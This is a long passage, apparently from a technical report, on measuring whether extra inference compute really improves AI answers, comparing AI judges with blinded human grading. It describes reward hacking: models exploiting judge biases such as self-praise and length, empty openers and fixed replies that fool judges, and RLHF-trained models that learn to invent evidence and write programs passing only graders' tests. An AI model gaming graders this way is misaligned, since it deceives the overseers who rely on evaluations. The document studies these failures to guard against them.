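Asking the same judge to score the winner again solves only part of the problem, because only some of the judge's error is random and changes with each reading. The rest, such as a preference for long answers, stays the same. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each kind of error has a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how far above an average draft the best of 64 drafts appears to be, in standard deviations of true quality.

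| Who scores the winning draft | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| The judge, using the score that picked the draft | 3.3 |
| The same judge, reading the draft again | 2.5 |
| An unbiased grader that took no part in the selection | 1.7 |

Only the last figure is the real gain. A second reading removes the random error, but a third of the gain it measures is still false.

### Where selection levels off

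In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, coverage reached 98% while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed near 41%. They tried three selectors: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. They report the plateau at several hundred samples in the abstract and at about 100 in the main text. The test had 128 problems, so the largest gain between 100 and 10,000 samples, 0.91 percentage points, equals about one problem.

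*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both plain and weighted voting converges to a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. In the weighted vote, an answer's weight approaches its share of the samples times its average score. Suppose 40% of samples give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one. If the right answer scores 0.8 on average and the wrong one 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.32 to 0.30. If the right answer scores only 0.7, it loses by 0.28 to 0.30, and more samples make that loss more certain. A scorer that is better than chance can therefore raise the limit without correcting the result on every question.

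Brown and colleagues' reward model did poorly even though the solutions contained the information it needed. The researchers read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer to grade-school problems, and the reasoning was sound in 96. A better verifier could have used that reasoning to tell right answers from lucky or wrong ones. The reward model had also scored highly on a standard test of reward models. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy on such tests may not match performance in best-of-N.

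Newer judges can do better than majority voting. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of choosing among mathematical proofs. In one, a judge reads each proof separately several times, and the proof with the best average verdict wins. In the other, the judge compares proofs in pairs, as in a tournament. Neither method was consistently better than the other.

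With separate readings, selection improved up to about 32 judgments per proof and then levelled off. The number of proofs stayed the same, and only the compute used for judging grew. One likely reason for the plateau is that averaging 32 readings removes nearly all the random error but none of the error that recurs in every reading. Combining different judges rarely beat the best single one. The exception was a small judge that the researchers trained on proofs from the same source as the test.

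Judging can also take more compute than writing the proofs. With 256 candidates, having the judge read each one 32 times would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. Mahdavi and colleagues instead used a knockout tournament to cut the candidates to 16 and then had the judge read each of those 32 times, which takes about 750 calls in total. On contest problems with numerical answers, this method clearly beat majority voting. On one hard proof problem from the 2025 US olympiad, it chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra compute never did.

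### What judges reward besides quality

Some judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) replaced answers to questions from five reasoning benchmarks with ten empty openers, such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". Judges marked these openers correct up to 80% of the time, even though the judges had the reference answer. The affected models included GPT-4o and verifiers built to grade answers. The researchers then retrained a judge to resist such openers, and it accepted almost none.

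This weakness matters for tests of reasoning budgets because a model that runs out of tokens may leave such a fragment. Suppose 1% of samples are fragments, and the judge gives its top score to 80% of them. A set of 100 samples then has a 55% chance of containing at least one fragment with the top score.

A fixed answer can also win on benchmarks where an AI judge compares models' open-ended replies. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives every prompt the same irrelevant reply, written to fool the judge. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, even after the benchmark's correction for length, and it scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Correcting for one known bias did not protect AlpacaEval from others.

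Length bias is a particular problem here because larger budgets often lead to longer answers. If a judge adds 0.1 points for each doubling in length, and answers grow from 300 to 1,200 words, the larger budget gains 0.2 points for length alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists length among the known biases of learned graders, along with an answer's position in a comparison and self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. Self-preference may raise all the scores about equally and cancel out when one model writes the answers at every budget, but not when the test compares that model with a rival.

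A grader can also agree with people fairly often by using surface cues, without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise marks it right only if the proof contains three hyphens in a row. On a public set of human-graded proofs, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and because some of the stronger ones separate sections with hyphens. This result does not show that GPT-4.1 relied on such cues.

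The researchers then trained a judge on proofs from the same collection. On a separate set, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On a test that was harder to game, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, the share rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect the judge had mostly learned to recognise poorly presented proofs.

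Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added known biases to a judge to measure the damage they cause. They trained a small model on the judge's score plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as praising its own answer, and tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without it stalled or fell. With the self-praise bonus, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

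The harm did not always show up in scores from another AI-judged benchmark. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. But its Arena-Hard score was 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. The researchers think Arena-Hard's judge may favor the same habits. These results come from training, which can teach a model a new habit, whereas selection can only pick out habits that some of the samples already have.

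The instructions given to a judge also change its verdicts. When Mahdavi and colleagues tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, 42% of the proofs it accepted under a general prompt were correct, compared with 94% under a strict olympiad prompt. The strict prompt also made it reject more than half of the correct proofs.

Even with a fixed prompt, a single verdict from an AI judge may be unreliable. Caldwell (*ProofJudge*, 2026) had six AI judges score the first and final versions of 218 contributions to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Human reviewers had sent back the first version and accepted the final one. The judges scored the accepted version higher 63.5% to 80.8% of the time, but when Caldwell repeated the test, between a fifth and nearly half of each judge's verdicts flipped. If a judge had a 63.5% chance of being right on every pair, independently in each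 run, 46% of its verdicts would flip, so a flip rate near one half means that individual verdicts carry little information.

Claude Sonnet 5's result, the best of the six judges, may be somewhat too high because the model also helped build the test. It selected contributions whose two versions differed significantly, which may have favoured pairs whose differences it could recognise.

### Stopping at the peak

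In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare selecting responses by proxy score to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the true score has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so if it rises and then falls, there is a single best selection strength.

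Their search method, HedgeTune, starts with a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile, works out how the expected true score changes with the strength of selection, and finds the point where it stops rising. For example, suppose an answer's true score equals its proxy percentile, written as a fraction, except that answers in the top 5% are worthless:

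| Number of answers | Average proxy percentile of the winner | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.07 |

The best number is four.

A second remedy, soft best-of-N, picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. When λ is zero, every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Like the cap that Huang and colleagues propose, a moderate λ keeps the highest-scoring answer from always being chosen.

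The third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between raising the proxy score and staying near the model's ordinary answers, and it has only one setting to tune. Its true score also falls if the average number of answers is too high, so it does not prevent reward hacking by itself.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after reversing the relation between proxy and true score among the top-scoring answers. With 5% of the answers affected, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% once there were around 50 answers to choose from. They then used Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which another reward model supplies the true scores. Tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true score and avoided the later fall. When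 a small model's scores were always inversely related to the true ones, the best setting was no selection.

True scores for the calibration are hard to get in practice. The researchers suggest an AI judge or a more expensive reward model as one source, but the tuned setting would then reflect that grader's errors. A larger reasoning budget also changes the answers, so a setting tuned at one budget may be wrong at another.

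### Ratings inside Google's Co-Scientist

One prominent claim that more inference compute improves scientific ideas relies mainly on automatic ratings. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which copies of Gemini 2.0 propose research hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis has a chess-style Elo rating that rises when it wins a comparison. The system develops new hypotheses from the top-rated ones and passes recurring criticisms to the copies that write and review later hypotheses.

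Across 203 research goals, the researchers divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups by time. The ratings of the best hypotheses rose from the first group to the last with no sign of levelling off. They conclude that more compute could bring further improvement.

The paper notes that Elo is not the system's direct optimisation target, but its supplement says that the rating "guides the self-improvement feedback loops". The same comparisons therefore help shape the hypotheses and measure their progress. The ratings would rise if later hypotheses were better science, but also if they were only better at answering the criticisms this judge tends to make. Elo ratings are also relative, so the rise shows that the judge preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones, but not that it would call them good.

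In the first of three checks, the researchers ran the system on GPQA science questions, which have known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. They also measured how often plain Gemini 2.0 got the same questions right, to account for differences in difficulty. This is useful evidence that the ratings are informative, but choosing among answers to a settled question is easier than judging a new idea. One of the system's reviewing agents, when run on a smaller model, ranked a correct GPQA answer above an incorrect one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

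Four AI judges ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other systems on 15 biomedical goals. All four judges put Co-Scientist first on average. Two of them were OpenAI models, so Gemini models' preference for Gemini outputs can't fully explain the result.

Third, biomedical experts ranked the same four systems on 11 of those goals without knowing which system produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. Random ranking would average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so chance could easily produce this result. The researchers say larger studies are needed.

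Even a clear win would not have tested the claim about compute, because the experts compared different systems, not early and late hypotheses from the same run. The laboratory work didn't test it either. Three of the first five drugs that experts chose from the system's leukaemia suggestions inhibited cancer cells, as did one of three more novel candidates, but nobody tested drugs from early in the runs for comparison. A direct test would be to show experts the top hypotheses from the first tenth of a run and from the whole run, in random order, and ask which they would rather pursue.

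### When a learned grader is worth using

Despite these weaknesses, many tests would be impossible without learned graders. Liu and colleagues point out that these graders work on new questions and in fields where reference answers are missing, expensive or hard to verify.

AI judges can also be cheap. The best judge in Caldwell's test cost $1.39 per pair of proofs. Two open models that agreed with reviewers about 70% of the time cost around $0.13, and the weakest judge cost $0.03. At those prices, a team can afford to grade thousands of answers at every reasoning budget, far more than it could ask experts to read.

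AI judges can also agree with people almost as often as human graders do. On the proofs where the hyphen rule did well, a vote of eight GPT-OSS-120B judgments was right 87.7% of the time, and Mahdavi and colleagues put human graders at about 90.4%. The remaining gap is too small to rank the strongest judges on this set, since many apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels.

A reference answer can make an AI judge much more accurate. On hard contest problems, giving GPT-OSS-120B the expected answer raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 86% to 99.6%. For Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, the share rose from 60% to 92%. But for proofs, a reference brought little or no improvement in most of the tests.

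### Why average agreement is not enough

A judge is usually tested on how often it agrees with people about ordinary answers, but the answers returned under a large sampling budget are chosen for their high scores. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of answers, accepting 5% of wrong ones and rejecting 5% of right ones. On an easy task where 60% of answers are right, 97% of the answers the judge accepts are right, but on a hard task where only 2% are right, the share falls to 28%. The judge's approval is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where extra samples matter most.

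Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had serious errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither giving it a correct solution nor taking a vote of five judgments fixed the problem. GPT-5 made these errors despite being a much stronger model than the one that wrote the proofs.

Graders can also be less reliable on unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models get less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A larger reasoning budget can change the format and length of an answer, so a judge's accuracy at one budget is weak evidence about its accuracy at another.

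### Checking a learned grader

The team with the 64 drafts can start by adding a second judge from a different model family and using it only for the final report. If the first judge's scores rise with the number of drafts but the second judge's stay flat, the gain is suspect. If both rise, the gain is more believable but still unproven, because the judges may share a bias, as the self-praise experiment suggests. As with hidden tests, the team must not use the second judge's scores to choose a prompt or a budget.

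Next, the team should compare drafts of similar length, ideally by asking for the same length, say 300 words, at every budget. Selecting drafts of similar length afterwards is less reliable, because the few short drafts from the larger budget may come from easier bugs. If the larger budget wins 64% of all comparisons but only 52% at equal length, most of its advantage came with the extra words. People would then have to decide whether those words helped the reader.

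The team should also mix deliberately bad drafts in with the real ones: an empty opener, a fixed reply, an explanation of a different bug, a padded copy of a good draft, and a good draft with one crucial fact reversed. The first three test for gross failures, and the last two for the subtler errors that selection is likely to exploit. Even if the judge rejects 100 out of 100 bad drafts, its true acceptance rate for such drafts could be about 3%, which is high enough to affect most sets of 64.

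Finally, people should grade a sample of the winning drafts at every budget, without knowing which budget each came from. A sample of ordinary drafts would miss the errors that become more common when the judge picks the winner. Suppose the judge's average score for the winners rises from 6.8 with one draft to 7.4 with 64. People grade 50 winners from each group, and their scores average 0.2 points below the judge's for the first group and 0.9 below for the second. The corrected averages are 6.6 and 6.5, so the correction removes the reported gain. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on the corrected change is about 0.6 points either way. The team would need to grade more drafts to rule out a small improvement.

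## Blinded human evaluation

The team with the date parser has to ask people whether its explanations are clear, because its AI judge may be rewarding something other than clarity. Essays, most professional documents, and mathematical proofs written in ordinary language also need human graders. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave AI graders a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and had them sort the proof into one of four categories from incorrect to correct. Gemini Deep Think, the grader with the smallest average error, chose the same category as the human graders 50.2% of the time.

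AI graders can also err consistently in one direction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Math-V2's proofs on one set of olympiad-level problems averaged 73.8 from AI judges and 61.9 from people. That 12-point inflation is as large as many of the gains from extra compute that an evaluator would want to measure. The Nemotron team then began scoring a proof zero if any single judge did.

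Human graders should not know each draft's reasoning budget, because a reader who knows that one draft used ten times as much reasoning as another may look harder for its strengths.

### Hiding the budget

Suppose the team wants to compare 200 explanations written with one million tokens and 200 written with ten million. Someone who isn't grading gives each explanation a random code, shuffles all 400 together, and keeps the key to the codes hidden until every score is in. If graders instead read one budget's explanations on Monday and the other's on Tuesday, the scores would also reflect changes in the graders' mood and experience.

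The answers themselves can also give the budget away:

| Clue | How to hide it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text, tool logs, token counts | Show only the finished answer |
| Waiting time | Deliver all answers at once, after every run has ended |
| File names and metadata | Rename the files and strip the metadata |
| Remarks about running out of tokens | Remove them at every budget, by a rule fixed in advance |
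| Fonts, headings, layout | Convert every answer to one template |
| Length | Ask for the same length at every budget |

Length and formatting are the hardest cues to blind because they can reveal the reasoning budget and also affect quality. Graders can first read a plain version of each answer in the shared template, then the original. If they prefer the larger-budget answer only in its original layout, the extra tokens mostly improved the formatting.

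A polished answer can also hide a mistake. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found that when models fail to solve a problem, they often produce elegant but incorrect proofs. They therefore compared the style of two proofs only when both were correct. They relied mainly on AI judges, but checking correctness before style also suits human graders. An engineer could first check that each explanation describes the fix accurately. Other readers could then rate clarity on the bugs where both budgets produced an accurate explanation.

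Each grader should see only one version from a chain of revised drafts. A grader who sees both the second and fourth versions of a text can often tell which came later, and may reward the visible effort or tire of the repetition. The exception is a direct comparison study, in which the grader sees two versions side by side, in random order, and chooses one.

The team can test its blinding by asking graders to guess which budget produced each explanation. If they guess right on 61 or more of 100 explanations, chance is unlikely to be the reason. But they may have noticed that better explanations tend to come from the larger budget, so the team should also ask what each guess was based on.

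### Essays revised for an AI judge

Human evaluation revealed a false gain in an experiment on essay editing. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays written by students for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and wrote feedback, and a second copy, the author, rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this for five rounds.

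The researchers let each copy see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations. With 23 essays, this made 92 revision chains and 460 edited essays per model. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They then hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. The annotators used the same rubric as the AI judge, scoring grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. The researchers shuffled the essays and assigned three annotators to each, and no annotator graded two essays from the same chain. A chain has six essays including the original, so each chain needed 18 of the 23 annotators.

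Under the rule, annotators could still read versions of the same student's story from different chains. If they shared the work evenly, each would have read about five edited versions of every original. Because of the shuffling, this repetition should not favour any particular round, but it may have made the scores less sensitive to real improvements.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores stagnated and fell in the last round. A second AI judge, identical except that it saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from judging essays inside the revision loop, not from GPT-3.5 being a lenient grader in general.

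The inflation also depended on how many previous rounds the author and judge could see. It was clear when both saw one round and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. A team that revises its drafts this way could therefore show the judge fewer rounds than the author, though the final score should still come from a grader outside the loop.

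The annotators agreed that grammar kept improving. Their scores for depth, detail and style either stopped rising after one revision or later fell. Five rounds might therefore have been worthwhile for someone who only wanted better grammar.

GPT-4 showed a smaller divergence. Its scores from human raters lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose towards the end. This could mean that stronger models are less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

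No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human readers on recent models. In the closest newer work, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training a model against an AI judge that has no reference answer can make the model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before grading cut its false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Human graders could do the same on problems short enough for them to solve.

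### Proofs chosen from eight attempts

Human grading can also confirm that extra compute helps. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect without being told which model wrote it. One judge was also a core author who knew the study's aims.

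To test best-of-N, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then choose one. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini assessed each proof separately and picked one it rated highly, accuracy rose to 36%. When it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, accuracy reached 47%. With separate assessment, accuracy stopped improving after five proofs, while with pairwise comparison it was still improving at eight. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better, so the advantage of pairwise comparison may depend on the judge.

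For 60 of these problems, the human judges graded all eight proofs. The blinding here is particularly strong because a proof gets the same grade whichever selection method picks it. Across 134 problems, many with grades only for the selected proofs, the best pairwise method still raised accuracy by 17%.

A second judge graded about 10% of the whole collection, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If their errors are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.904. But the errors are probably not independent, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and both judges can miss a well-hidden error.

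Selection might favour proofs with well-hidden errors. Suppose the judges reject 5% of correct proofs and accept 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but accept 15% of the wrong ones that win the tournament. The true success rates would then be about 23% for a single proof and 40% for the winner, so most of the measured gain would remain.

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested how well four models judged proofs. All except Qwen3-235B were less accurate on their own proofs than on other models'. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the other models'. o4-mini was also less accurate on its own proofs, and the best-of-N experiment used it to judge them, so a different judge might have selected better ones.

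### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blinded comparisons to grade office work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and accounting. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human expert. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times and three graders assessed each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

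The blinding was imperfect, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, and some models were still recognisable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. These habits matter less in a test of one model at several reasoning budgets, because they are likely to appear at every budget.

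Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort and report that performance improved with effort. In describing this experiment, they do not say whether experts or GDPval's automatic grader scored the results, and they mention human preferences only for a separate test, in which a better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

The effort result is weaker evidence than GDPval's main comparisons because an automatic grader scored it, while experts graded the main comparisons. The automatic grader was based on GPT-5 at high effort, and it agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Over the whole set, it agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

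Testing one model at three effort levels under the main protocol would take 5,940 comparisons and more than 5,940 hours of expert time, which is an obvious reason to use an automatic grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that used GDPval tasks, relied on an AI judge for its main results. In a check against human experts, the judge agreed on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 55% to 84%, so the judge could be nearly as good as an expert or only slightly better than chance.

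Comparing two effort levels directly would save much of the experts' grading time. GDPval compares each model's work with a human's, so the effect of effort has to be estimated as the difference between two uncertain win rates. If the human and model work is all of similar quality, asking graders to choose between the low-effort and high-effort versions gives the same precision with about a quarter as many judgments.

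### Few studies hide the effort level

Blinded human tests of a single model at different effort levels are still rare. One of the closest studies, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), asked seven students of English or psychology to choose the better story from pairs of short stories, each with one by GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 and one by a newer model trained to reason. The students saw the pairs in random order and did not know which model had written which story.

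The researchers ran GPT-5 at two settings on the same 20 story ideas. At "auto", the model chose how long to reason and used an average of 7,846 reasoning tokens. At "high", it averaged 11,606. Readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of judgments at "auto" and 62.9% at "high", a difference of four votes out of 140. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points, so it can't rule out a worthwhile gain or a loss. Readers never compared the two GPT-5 settings directly, and "high" used only about 50% more reasoning tokens than "auto".

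On average, two readers also gave the same answer to a question only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute this to differences in taste. Each reader was fairly consistent about which qualities mattered, and all seven agreed on a few pairs where the difference was clear.

The study's AI judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while 55.2% of human votes went to the reasoning model. The judge chose GPT-5 every time at both settings, so GPT-5's win rate with this judge could not have shown any benefit from the higher setting.

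In a Google DeepMind experiment, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of compute levels (*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). They ran versions of Gemini Deep Think on 30 olympiad-style problems, once per problem at each compute level and without tools, and human experts graded the proofs. Scores rose substantially as compute increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. A January 2026 version reached the same score as the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the compute.

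This is good evidence that large budgets can produce better proofs, not just proofs that an AI judge prefers. The position of the plateau is less certain. Solving one more of the 30 problems raises the score by 3.3 points, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes both versions' curves as rising steadily, with the newer one reaching about 90%, where few marks are left to gain. In describing the experiment, Feng and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew the compute level. Knowing it may matter little when proofs are graded against a fixed guideline, but it could affect how much partial credit a flawed proof receives.

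### Errors that persuade people

Blinded graders can still miss mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model to win human approval. On questions about long passages, the reward came from models that imitated human judgments. On programming problems, it came from passing two simple tests, which stood in for the quick checks people tend to make.

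Human graders assessed the model's responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program. They approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers to questions after the model was trained, and 14.3 points more of the programs, though the share that was correct hardly changed. On tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong responses that graders approved rose by about 24 points for questions and 18 for programs.

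The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs that passed the graders' own tests but failed on other inputs. The graders also had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so they could check only a few points.

These models were small and are now outdated, and the effect came from training rather than extra inference compute. However, best-of-N with a reward model trained on hurried human judgments could select the same kind of answer whenever one appears among the samples. Equally hurried graders in a blinded test would then report an improvement.

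More review time is the obvious remedy, but it can make evaluation slow. Each comparison in GDPval took an hour. Verification aids may help judges use that time better. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving judges a summary by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps in each proof without giving a verdict. Judges said the summaries helped them find errors faster. To check whether the summaries also swayed the judges, the researchers compared o4-mini's own verdicts with theirs and found that the two agreed about as often after the change as before. They still left the summaries out of the best-of-N experiment, because o4-mini chose the proofs there and could have influenced the grades as well.

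For specialised work, graders also need the right expertise. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several graders independently scored answers to 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Two graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know of a theorem the model cited. More graders with the same gap in knowledge would not have fixed this.

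A panel of specialists can check answers to research-level problems, but it is hard to assemble. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the First Proof project used 30 mathematicians to check four AI systems' answers to ten unpublished research problems. The jurors were anonymous, which protects them from pressure but does not by itself prevent them from knowing which system wrote each answer.

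Models can also reduce graders' work by reporting when they fail to solve a problem. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, submitted solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of the submitted solutions were correct. Evaluators should still count the missing answers, because otherwise a larger budget could appear to improve accuracy when it only made the agent more selective.

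### How many judgments a small preference needs

Suppose readers prefer explanations from the larger budget 55% of the time and those from the smaller one 45% of the time, leaving ties aside. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number of independent judgments needed to detect such a preference as

n = 2.63/δ²,

where δ is the distance from 50%. This gives a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Here δ is 0.05, so the team needs about 1,050 judgments. A 65% preference would need only about a ninth as many, in line with the 114 that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculated for a study of AI judges in medicine.

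If 20% of judgments are ties, the team has to collect about 1,315 to get 1,050 that favour one budget. Counting each tie as half a vote for each budget requires almost the same total. Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem, because readers with no preference have to guess, which pulls the result towards 50%.

These figures assume that every judgment concerns a different bug. If several readers judge the same pair of explanations, their votes are partly redundant, and the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readers per pair and ρ is the correlation between their votes. With three readers and a correlation of 0.2 (two readers who both have a preference agree about 60% of the time), the factor is 1.4, so the team needs about 1,840 judgments on 614 bugs.

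| Design | Judgments | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| One reader per pair, no ties | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| One reader per pair, 20% ties | 1,315 | 1,315 |
| Three readers per pair, 20% ties | 1,840 | 614 |

Using three readers more than halves the number of bugs but takes 40% more reading. Making 1,840 judgments takes 92 hours at three minutes per comparison, and would take one person 46 working weeks at an hour each.

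Adding readers, like repeating runs, can't make up for having only 100 bugs. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same bug, even an unlimited number of readers per bug provides no more information than five independent judgments, or 500 across all the bugs. The team needs at least 263 bugs to detect a 55% preference reliably, and far more with a practical number of readers.

Having too few readers can be just as limiting. In the story study, one reader chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. Suppose preference rates vary between readers with a standard deviation of ten points around the average of 55%. With five readers, that variation alone gives the result a standard error of 4.5 points, almost as large as the preference the team hopes to detect. With 40 readers, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, so the team should recruit more readers before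 asking each reader for more judgments.

Even large collections of votes are often too small to detect a difference. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. In 17.6% of the pairs, the preference was within ten points of an even split, and a preference that small can take hundreds or thousands of votes to detect. As with right-or-wrong tasks, failing to find a difference does not show that two budgets are equally good. A team that can't collect enough judgments can run a pilot of 30 to 100, estimate the total it would need, and report that the test was too small to settle the question.
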